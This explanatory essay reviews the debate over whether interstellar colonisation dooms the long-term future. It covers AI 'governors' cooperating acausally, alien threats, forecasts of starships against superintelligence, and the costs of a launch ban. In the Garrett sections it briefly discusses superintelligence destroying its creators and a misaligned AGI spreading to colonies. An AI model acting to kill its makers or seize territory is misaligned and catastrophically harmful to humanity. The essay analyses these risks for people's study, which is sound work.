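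Suppose two governors 50,000 light-years apart can each run a risky experiment that brings a local benefit of 1 but exposes the other to an expected harm of 3. If both run it, each ends up with −2, and if neither does, each gets 0. Each governor seems to gain 1 by going ahead, whatever the other does. But if the two run the same program and face the same choice, they will make the same decision. The only possible results are then 0 for both or −2 for both, so each should hold back.

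The governors needn't be identical for this reasoning to work. If the two make the same choice with probability *p*, a governor that holds back has an expected payoff of −3(1 − *p*), and one that goes ahead has an expected payoff of 1 − 3*p*. Holding back is better if *p* is greater than two-thirds. Causal decision theorists reject this argument because they think an agent should consider only what its choice will cause, and nothing a governor does now can change what another is deciding 50,000 light-years away. On their view, each should run the experiment, even though both would be better off if neither did. The makers would have to settle that dispute, or at least make sure that all the governors took the same side.

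The commenter Sharmake thought the biggest uncertainty in the debate was how far acausal trade could replace communication. In Sharmake's view, if it could fully replace the messages empires normally need to suppress rebellions, most galactic risks would be fairly easy to avoid. Another commenter, OscarD, also thought acausal trade might be crucial once civilisation had spread too far for its parts to interact normally.

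Stone found this point really interesting but wasn't sure anyone could be confident enough in acausal trade to stake a civilisation's long-term survival on it. Stone couldn't imagine humanity taking part in such trade if it expanded before it had superintelligence. Stone also saw a good argument for expecting other spacefaring civilisations to destroy their rivals systematically instead of trading with them. Sharmake replied that humanity is probably alone in the observable universe, so it would only have to trade with its own descendants. Sharmake also expected a superintelligence to take over the world before anyone settled the stars, which would leave rogue settlers very little time to escape.

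Copies of one governor would have limited use for acausal trade, because they already share their goals. They mainly need a common plan, which their makers could supply before departure. Two army units that have lost contact can still meet at dawn at a place agreed beforehand. The plan would fail in situations that nobody had foreseen, and it would then be useful for the copies to predict one another. But each copy would have to guess what the others had learned since its latest news of them, and news from the far side of the galaxy would be about 100,000 years old.

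Trade with settlers or rivals who have different goals is more doubtful. It works only with parties that want something the others can provide. Somebody who wanted to end all suffering by destroying the galaxy might accept a promise to reduce suffering elsewhere, but somebody who wanted only destruction would have no reason to bargain. Like moral convergence, the bargain would have to hold almost everywhere, because a single system that broke it could destroy the rest. Acausal trade could make cooperation more common, but the governor would still need local police for those who didn't cooperate.

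### Civilisations that humans didn't found

Stone wants the governor to integrate itself into emerging alien civilisations or work with them, because an alien disaster could kill humanity's descendants however well they behaved. One section of the essay is titled "If aliens exist, there is no long-term future". A bubble of vacuum decay from an alien laboratory might already be on its way, and nobody would see it coming. In the rest of the plan, Stone assumes that humanity is alone.

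Estimates of whether humanity is alone differ widely. Naudé cites one calculation that about 36 communicating civilisations exist in the Milky Way, and another that humanity should meet an expanding civilisation in around 500 million years. Sandberg finds it plausible that expanding civilisations exist but are too far away to have reached us, and that we might start to notice them in about a billion years.

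Joseph Chu, a commenter on Stone's essay, questioned the hazards themselves on the basis of the universe's age. Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce a civilisation, so others could have arisen during the previous 9 billion. Chu argued that since nobody has yet destroyed this part of the universe, we may be alone in the galaxy, the hazards may be exaggerated, or benign aliens may already be protecting us. Stone replied that aliens who emerged earlier would have killed us, so we could only find ourselves in a place where none had. Chu partly agreed, because disasters that spread no faster than light would leave some regions untouched for a long time, and we must be living in one of them. But our survival is equally compatible with peaceful neighbours, whom Chu called "Gardeners", so it is very weak evidence about whether aliens exist or how dangerous they are.

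The governor's task would be easiest if it reached a planet before intelligent life evolved there. A copy in orbit could watch for millions of years while life developed, and decide what to do long before the inhabitants built anything dangerous. Stone therefore suggests that the governance system, once it exists, should probably spread as fast as possible, either to prevent independent alien civilisations from emerging or to collaborate with them. Preventing a civilisation from emerging could deny billions of beings their existence because of what a few of them might do. "Integrating" the governor into a young civilisation seems milder, though people on Earth would probably call it conquest if aliens did it to them.

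A civilisation with its own superintelligence would be much harder to deal with. Naudé thinks that any advanced aliens we meet will probably be superintelligent machines, and offers the Dark Forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, as an argument that they will be dangerous. It assumes that no civilisation can be certain of another's intentions, partly because distance makes communication difficult, and that a weak civilisation may suddenly advance and become a threat. Naudé concludes that each civilisation should hide, and should destroy any other it discovers.

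Naudé models this as a game in which Earth broadcasts a signal and an alien civilisation receives it. If the aliens reply or stay silent, both sides get nothing. If they strike, Earth suffers an infinite loss and the aliens gain something, because Earth can never threaten them. Striking is therefore the aliens' best move, and Earth should not broadcast. But the game's assumptions guarantee this conclusion, because peaceful contact is worth nothing and the aliens lose nothing by striking and always succeed.

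More realistic numbers can change the result. Suppose a successful strike is worth 10 to the aliens, a failed one costs them 100 in retaliation, and peaceful contact is worth 1. They should strike only if their chance of success is above about 92 per cent. A civilisation spread over many stars would be very hard to destroy that reliably, especially if defenders have the advantage at long range. Vacuum decay would destroy it, but would also kill the attackers unless the expansion of the universe protected them. The Dark Forest is therefore a bigger worry for a civilisation on one planet than for the galactic civilisation that Stone's governor would protect.

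Naudé accepts that the argument may project human habits onto machines, and mentions the view that superintelligences might prefer to cooperate or avoid one another. Naudé still recommends developing AI faster, because humanity may need it to detect aliens and defend itself. Naudé's own figures make this a weak reason for haste. If the first meeting is 500 million years away, spending an extra century on making AI safe would use one five-millionth of the time available.

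Even a peaceful meeting would be difficult if the aliens had also built a governor to Stone's specification. Each governor would have to be impossible to overthrow and able to stop any actor, including the other governor, from causing a galactic disaster. They couldn't both have that power. They might agree on a joint rule against vacuum decay, which would threaten both equally, and otherwise leave each other's territory alone. Each would then have to trust inspections it didn't control, and perhaps accept limits on goals that its makers had worked hard to make unchangeable.

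## Whether superintelligence or starships will come first, and what waiting costs

Humanity will have to decide whether to launch without a superintelligence only if starships are ready first. A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* thought this so unlikely that they called much of the essay's framing "moot". On this view, humanity will almost certainly build a superintelligence long before it becomes an interstellar civilisation. The superintelligence would have time to learn all the physics there is and take control of the material world, so nobody inside the civilisation could cause a physical disaster. Outsiders would have no better technology, and if they wrecked one place, the civilisation could restore it from backups elsewhere.

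Lukas Finnveden made a more cautious version of the argument. He expects interstellar colonisation to be so difficult and slow that very smart AIs will probably come first, with plenty of time to work out solutions, provided people solve alignment. He is also fairly optimistic that people would act if colonisation were predictably going to doom the future.

If both are right that superintelligence will come first, humanity won't have to decide whether to wait for it, but will still have to decide how much power to give it. The commenter assumes that it will govern. If it only gives advice, or if several rival countries each own one, settlers could still leave with no government over them. And if it has the wrong goals, its early arrival makes nobody safer.

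Stone replied to the commenter that the date that matters is the launch of the first mission able to spread by itself. That launch could make an interstellar civilisation inevitable, even though the civilisation may take thousands of years to grow. Stone finds it very plausible that this mission will leave before superintelligence exists. Transformative AI, by which Stone means AI that sets off explosive technological growth, would presumably come before superintelligence and might make starships possible. Stone fears a period when AI has greatly sped up engineering without making people much wiser, and they send out ships in haste.

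### What the forecasts are about

Stone's essay cites forecasts of a 25 per cent chance of a crewed interstellar mission by 2116 and an even chance by 2248. These closely match the forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, for the question *When will a crewed spacecraft enter interstellar space for the first time?* The 142 forecasters who answered gave a median of 2244, with a 25 per cent chance that it happens by 2113 and a 25 per cent chance that it takes until after 2500.

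If that title is read literally, the crew wouldn't have to go near another star. Interstellar space begins where the stream of particles from the Sun ends. The uncrewed Voyager 1 crossed that boundary in 2012, after covering less than a two-thousandth of the distance to Proxima Centauri. A crew could cross it and come home, so the first settlement might come much later than these forecasts suggest.

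Other estimates for crewed missions are similar. Centauri Dreams' *to the stars with human crews* (2024) quotes Les Johnson, who worked on solar sails at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. He thinks a crewed ship would need at least fusion engines, and that the necessary technology is perhaps 100 to 200 years away.

Probes could leave sooner, since they need no food or air. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) thinks the first successful probes of the kind studied by Breakthrough Starshot might fly before the end of this century. Starshot is a project to push tiny sails towards Proxima with a powerful laser. But according to Centauri Dreams' *interstellar flight in the news* (2012), the propulsion researcher Marc Millis calculated that humanity wouldn't have enough energy for a probe to Alpha Centauri until about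 2463 at the earliest, unless trends in energy use or in spaceflight's share of it changed radically.

Optimistic predictions about interstellar flight have been wrong before. Centauri Dreams records a bet with Tibor Pacher, who predicted that the first interstellar mission would launch by 2025. In September 2026, Centauri Dreams' *Fermi Explorer* (2026) still described the first deliberate attempt to send a payload to another star as yet to happen.

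Stone worries about the departure of a colony ship whose descendants might move on, or of a probe that can copy itself, and none of these is a forecast of such a departure. A Starshot sail would fly past its target without stopping, and it couldn't build anything.

Forecasts about AI have a similar problem, because many of them concern AGI rather than superintelligence. To meet the criteria in Metaculus's best-known question about general AI, a single system must pass for human in a two-hour conversation, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and do well on sets of exam and programming questions. A system could do all this and still be no better than a good engineer at designing a starship. A date for AGI is therefore at most a date by which superintelligence might begin to look close. Garrett, who does write about superintelligence, thinks it could arrive within a few decades,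 while a self-sustaining civilisation on several planets may take many decades or even centuries.

If he's right, superintelligence will come first by a wide margin. Even if it took another hundred years, it would arrive more than a century before the median date for a crew in interstellar space. But AI could bring starships forward. Suppose the first self-spreading mission needs an economy a thousand times as large as today's. At 2 per cent growth a year, reaching that size would take about 350 years. If AI raised growth to 30 per cent, it would take about 26.

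Starships would then come first only if AI could run a booming industry throughout those 26 years without becoming able to outthink its designers. That could happen if progress stalled or governments deliberately held AI at that level. A long pause before superintelligence might be wise for other reasons, but it would lengthen the period Stone worries about. Anyone who favours such a pause therefore has a reason to favour launch controls too.

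### How little a launch might need

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) works out what it would take to send probes to every galaxy humanity could reach. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a replicator, the part that copies itself, weighing 30 grams. A launcher in space accelerates the probe, so it has to carry only enough fuel to stop.

| Engine for stopping | Mass at launch | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach |
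|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million |
| Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 99% | 4.13 billion |

The fusion version needs the most energy, but collectors around the Sun could power all its launches, with two probes for each galaxy, in about six hours. The fission version would take half an hour.

Machines would take Mercury apart to build the collectors. They would start with one square kilometre of solar panels and turn the metal they dug up into more collectors, whose power would let them dig faster. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four.

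These figures depend heavily on the 30-gram replicator, which nobody knows how to build. Armstrong and Sandberg give 500 tonnes as a cautious upper limit, based on a design from 1980. With replicators that heavy, the fusion launches would need 11,400 years of the collectors' output instead of six hours.

The full programme would be impossible to hide, because dismantling Mercury would be visible across the Solar System. But a single working replicator could begin the expansion by building its own collectors at another star, and launching it would take far less energy. By the same rocket formula, a 30-gram replicator with a fission engine, bound for a nearby star at a tenth of light speed, would weigh less than 400 grams at launch. A large power station could supply the energy in about four days. This estimate is very optimistic, because no known fission reactor could be that small, but it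 suggests that the replicator is a bigger obstacle than the energy.

The replicator's AI might have to be very capable. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) assumes that such probes need AI. A probe would have to find metal on an unsurveyed asteroid, refine it and correct its own mistakes, with help years away. But Armstrong and Sandberg point out that an acorn weighs about a gram and builds a large solar-powered factory for making more acorns. They assume that people will eventually be able to automate any task, which sounds close to AGI but falls short of superintelligence. This supports Stone's view that a self-spreading mission could come before superintelligence, although the gap might be short.

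Starships will also launch only if somebody wants to send them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), a paper on why nobody has seen aliens, argues that a civilisation with AI and self-running industry would have good reasons to send out quiet probes, archives or "seed systems". It might lose interest in planting flags and sending heroic crews but still want to preserve life and knowledge. If humans reason the same way, the pressure to launch will begin as soon as industry can run itself, whether or not a superintelligence exists by then.

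### When departure becomes irreversible

An early launch may not decide who settles a star first, because a faster ship could overtake it. Suppose a ship leaves for a star 4.2 light-years away at 1 per cent of light speed. The trip takes 420 years. A second ship leaves 200 years after the first, travels at half the speed of light and takes 8.4 years. It passes the first ship about halfway, in year 204, and arrives in year 208. Those on board then have about 212 years to prepare for the first ship's settlers.

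If the star is *d* light-years away and the ships travel at fractions *v*₁ and *v*₂ of light speed, the second ship arrives before the first if it leaves less than *d*/*v*₁ − *d*/*v*₂ years later. The table applies this to a star 4.2 light-years away and a second ship travelling at half the speed of light.

| Speed of the first ship | Its travel time | Time left to send the pursuer |
|---|---|---|
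| 1% of light speed | 420 years | About 412 years |
| 5% | 84 years | About 76 years |
| 10% | 42 years | About 34 years |
| 25% | 17 years | About 8 years |

A slow ship leaves centuries to change course, but a fast one leaves almost no time. Stone expects any mission in the next couple of decades to be slow, and doubts that the first settlers would hurry on to another star. Stone therefore thinks a mission sent after transformative AI could probably catch up with them.

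The prospect of being overtaken also discourages early launches, and engineers have long debated how long to wait for better engines before sending anything. Some people will go ahead anyway for symbolic reasons. Fermi Explorer, for example, is a proposal to send a payload towards another star at roughly the speed of the Voyager probes. At that speed, covering the distance to Proxima would take about 75,000 years. The mission would be harmless in Stone's terms, as long as the payload couldn't copy itself.

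Catching up with settlers is easier than controlling them. They may have left to escape the government now following them, and they never agreed to the new one. Stone suggests inviting them to join, but admits that this has "bad vibes" and that star systems might be easy to defend in the short term. If the pursuers reach the star first, they can at least set the terms on which the settlers arrive. If they arrive 200 years after the settlers, whose industry has grown by 3 per cent a year, they will face an economy about 370 times its original size and might have to conquer it or leave it alone.

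Self-replicating probes are even harder to catch, as Stone acknowledged in replying to Finnveden, because the pursuers must find every copy. Probes missed in a single system could start the process again. If the number of probe-occupied systems starts at one and doubles every 500 years, there will be 1,024 after 5,000 years. If the pursuers have a 99 per cent chance of finding and stopping the probes in each system, their chance of stopping them all is only about one in 30,000.

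A recall signal would travel faster than any ship. It would have to leave within about 38 years of launch to reach a ship travelling at a tenth of light speed before the ship arrived at a star 4.2 light-years away. For a probe travelling at 99 per cent of light speed, the limit would be about 15 days. The probe's makers would also have to design it before launch to listen for the signal and obey it.

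### What a ban would cost

Stone would prefer to avoid all interstellar travel until people have solved these problems, but calls this a personal preference rather than a strong opinion. The essay says humanity may have to prevent missions until it is certain that the government on board would either stop further spread or prevent galactic disasters. A ship that could settle one star and go no further might therefore be allowed to leave.

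Humanity could use the delay for the long reflection. A speaker on an 80,000 Hours podcast argued that people might want to decide what should be true for all their descendants while everyone still lives on or just above one planet, because they will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate.

A ban would be easiest to enforce now, while only a few organisations can send anything out of the Solar System. It would become harder as people settled the asteroids and the outer planets, where a small launcher could escape notice. Inspectors might do better to control self-replicating machines than ships, since the machines could be small enough to hide in ordinary cargo.

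In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives would be lost by delaying colonisation of the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. If each of its 10 trillion stars could support 10 billion people, every second of delay would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. If people could live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

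Bostrom nevertheless concluded that people who want to maximise total well-being should care much more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a small fraction of what is available. If the future would otherwise last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 per cent of it. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point gains about as much. Bostrom himself estimated that such a reduction would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

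On the same assumption, a century-long ban would lose one part in 10 million of the future's value. It would also put some galaxies permanently out of reach. A ship at nearly light speed could only ever reach places within about 16 billion light-years, measured in today's distances, and the expansion of the universe reduces that limit by about one light-year every year. The reachable volume therefore shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, or one part in 50 million a century. The two losses total roughly one part in 8 million of the future's value, so the ban would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of losing everything by more than that.

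That threshold is very low, but the calculation leaves out two larger losses. The first is that waiting might expose humanity to dangers at home that interstellar settlements could have protected it from. Ord's estimate of the natural existential risk over the next century, one in 10,000, is about 800 times the loss just calculated. However, a ban on interstellar missions would still allow settlements within the Solar System, which would protect against many of the same dangers. An interstellar mission would add little protection in its first century anyway, since the settlers would probably still be travelling or struggling to feed themselves.

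The ban might also become permanent. If there were a 1 per cent chance of that, and staying in the Solar System forever meant losing nearly all the future's value, the expected loss would be about 80,000 times the loss from a century's delay. Stone's demand for certainty makes a permanent ban more likely, because we may never be certain that a government will work for billions of years. It would be safer to end the ban once the estimated risk had fallen below an agreed level than to wait for proof.

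The calculation also assumes that failing to create happy people is a loss. Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be better only if it's better for somebody, and that nobody is harmed by never having existed. On that view, the trillions of lives in Bostrom's figures don't count against waiting. But Bostrom points out that people who hold this view may have a different reason to hurry, because those alive today could enjoy the benefits of settling space only if technology advanced quickly enough to keep them alive until then. A ban on departures needn't slow medicine, so it would conflict with this aim much less than a general halt to technology would.

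### Leaving early to escape AI

Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, thinks it is dangerous to delay settling other worlds, because superintelligence might destroy a civilisation that still lives on one planet. He suggests that this has happened elsewhere and that it explains why nobody has detected aliens. AI would then be a Great Filter, a barrier that stops nearly all civilisations from becoming visible across space.

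Garrett's estimate uses the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate of star formation by a series of fractions, such as the share of suitable planets where life begins, and by the number of years a civilisation sends out radio signals. With optimistic values for the fractions, the number of such civilisations in the galaxy is about a hundredth of their average lifetime in years. If AI usually ends them within 100 to 200 years, there would be only one or two at a time. But Garrett notes that biologists suggest much lower values for some of the fractions, which would explain the absence of detected signals even if AI were harmless.

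Garrett recommends strict international regulation of AI and faster progress towards living on several planets. If AI destroyed one settlement, the others might survive and learn from the mistake. Isolated settlements could also test advanced AI without endangering everybody.

Garrett's own timetable makes settlement a poor way to escape the danger from superintelligence. Superintelligence may be decades away, while Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, cites a study estimating that a Martian colony would need at least about a century before it could feed a million people. Regulation would have to delay superintelligence until the settlements were self-sufficient, and Garrett thinks regulation will be very difficult, if not impossible.

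A hostile superintelligence could also follow the settlers. Garrett says that machines would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. Gottlieb repeats Ord's warning that a misaligned AGI that struck Earth would probably reach every colony. Radio signals reach Mars in minutes, so an AI might not need to send a ship there.

Garrett's explanation of the silent sky works only if superintelligences that kill their makers usually die with them or remain hard to detect. If they usually survived and spread through the galaxy, astronomers might expect to see them. Settlements would offer good protection from an AI that destroyed itself in the same catastrophe, for example by starting a nuclear war, but little from one that survived and tried to expand its territory.

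Garrett's proposal is mostly compatible with Stone's ban, since settlements on Mars or in the asteroid belt wouldn't start an interstellar expansion. The two would conflict if people decided that only another star was far enough away to be safe from a superintelligence. They would then launch before one existed, and nobody would yet know how to govern the settlements they founded.

### Whether to go at all

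Other critics think a delay isn't enough. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in his book *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale expansion into space would create more dangers than it removed. Gottlieb sums up Deudney's six main worries. Expansion could bring new kinds of war, worsen natural threats, loosen restraints on dangerous technology and make totalitarian rule easier. It could also split humanity into species with little in common and release dangers nobody has yet imagined.

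Deudney's work inspired a related argument in Torres's *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018). Settlers would adapt to different worlds and redesign their own bodies and minds, until their descendants could hardly understand one another. Each group would then arm itself because it couldn't trust its neighbours, and the neighbours would see those weapons as preparation for an attack. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even if everyone wants peace.

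On Earth, governments and deterrence help to prevent attacks. Torres thinks neither would work in space. Police would be of little use if they took decades to arrive, and threats of retaliation deter attackers only if the victims can identify them. With billions of possible culprits, victims often couldn't. A settlement might therefore strike first out of fear.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He argues that aggression is largely a product of natural selection, so beings who control their own evolution may lose it. They would also have little to gain from conquest, because the galaxy has billions of undefended stars and a desperate defender could destroy whatever the attacker wanted. Differences between groups will also grow on Earth, he says, as people modify themselves. If diversity leads to war, the same argument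 would justify suppressing diversity on Earth, which he finds repugnant.

Ćirković is probably right that interstellar plunder would rarely be profitable, but that doesn't address accidents or people who want destruction for its own sake. He dismisses weapons that could destroy a galaxy because pulling its stars apart would take the complete conversion of more than 3,000 Suns into energy. But a disaster could kill everyone in the galaxy and leave nearly all its stars in place. Self-replicating weapons, for example, would do this one system at a time.

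He also appeals to the "asteroid test", which treats a man-made risk as acceptable if it is smaller than the largest unavoidable natural one, traditionally the chance of about one in 100 million a year that an asteroid causes human extinction. The test may be reasonable for one planet, but if each of 100 million star systems ran that much risk of causing a galactic disaster, there would be about one disaster a year. For the galaxy as a whole to pass the test, each system's risk could be at most one in 10 million billion a year.

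Ćirković's stronger argument against staying home is that it would leave the galaxy to any other intelligent species. A permanent ban on colonisation would prevent only the disasters that humans might cause, and Earth would be an easy target for any caused by other species.

Gottlieb tentatively favours settlement. He agrees that distance limits government, citing an analysis of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires suggesting that a state can't hold together if messages take more than about three months to travel one way. Mars is well within that limit, but Proxima Centauri is far outside it. However, he rejects Deudney's claim that expansion would loosen restraints on superintelligence. He argues that settlers would know distance couldn't protect them from it, and he expects people to develop it before or alongside space colonisation, if they develop it at all.

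Gottlieb's case for settlement does not require an early start. Humanity could wait until it is wiser or has cheaper ships, unless it is living through a period of unusually high risk. He also explains why people who agree about the dangers may still disagree about going. Their decision depends on how many happy lives they think would make up for one life of extreme suffering, and how many happy lives they expect the future to contain for each life of extreme suffering. If two people both expect 1,000, the one who thinks 100 would be enough should want humanity to survive and spread, while the one who thinks it would take 10,000 should expect a larger population to make things worse and would have no reason to regret the delay.
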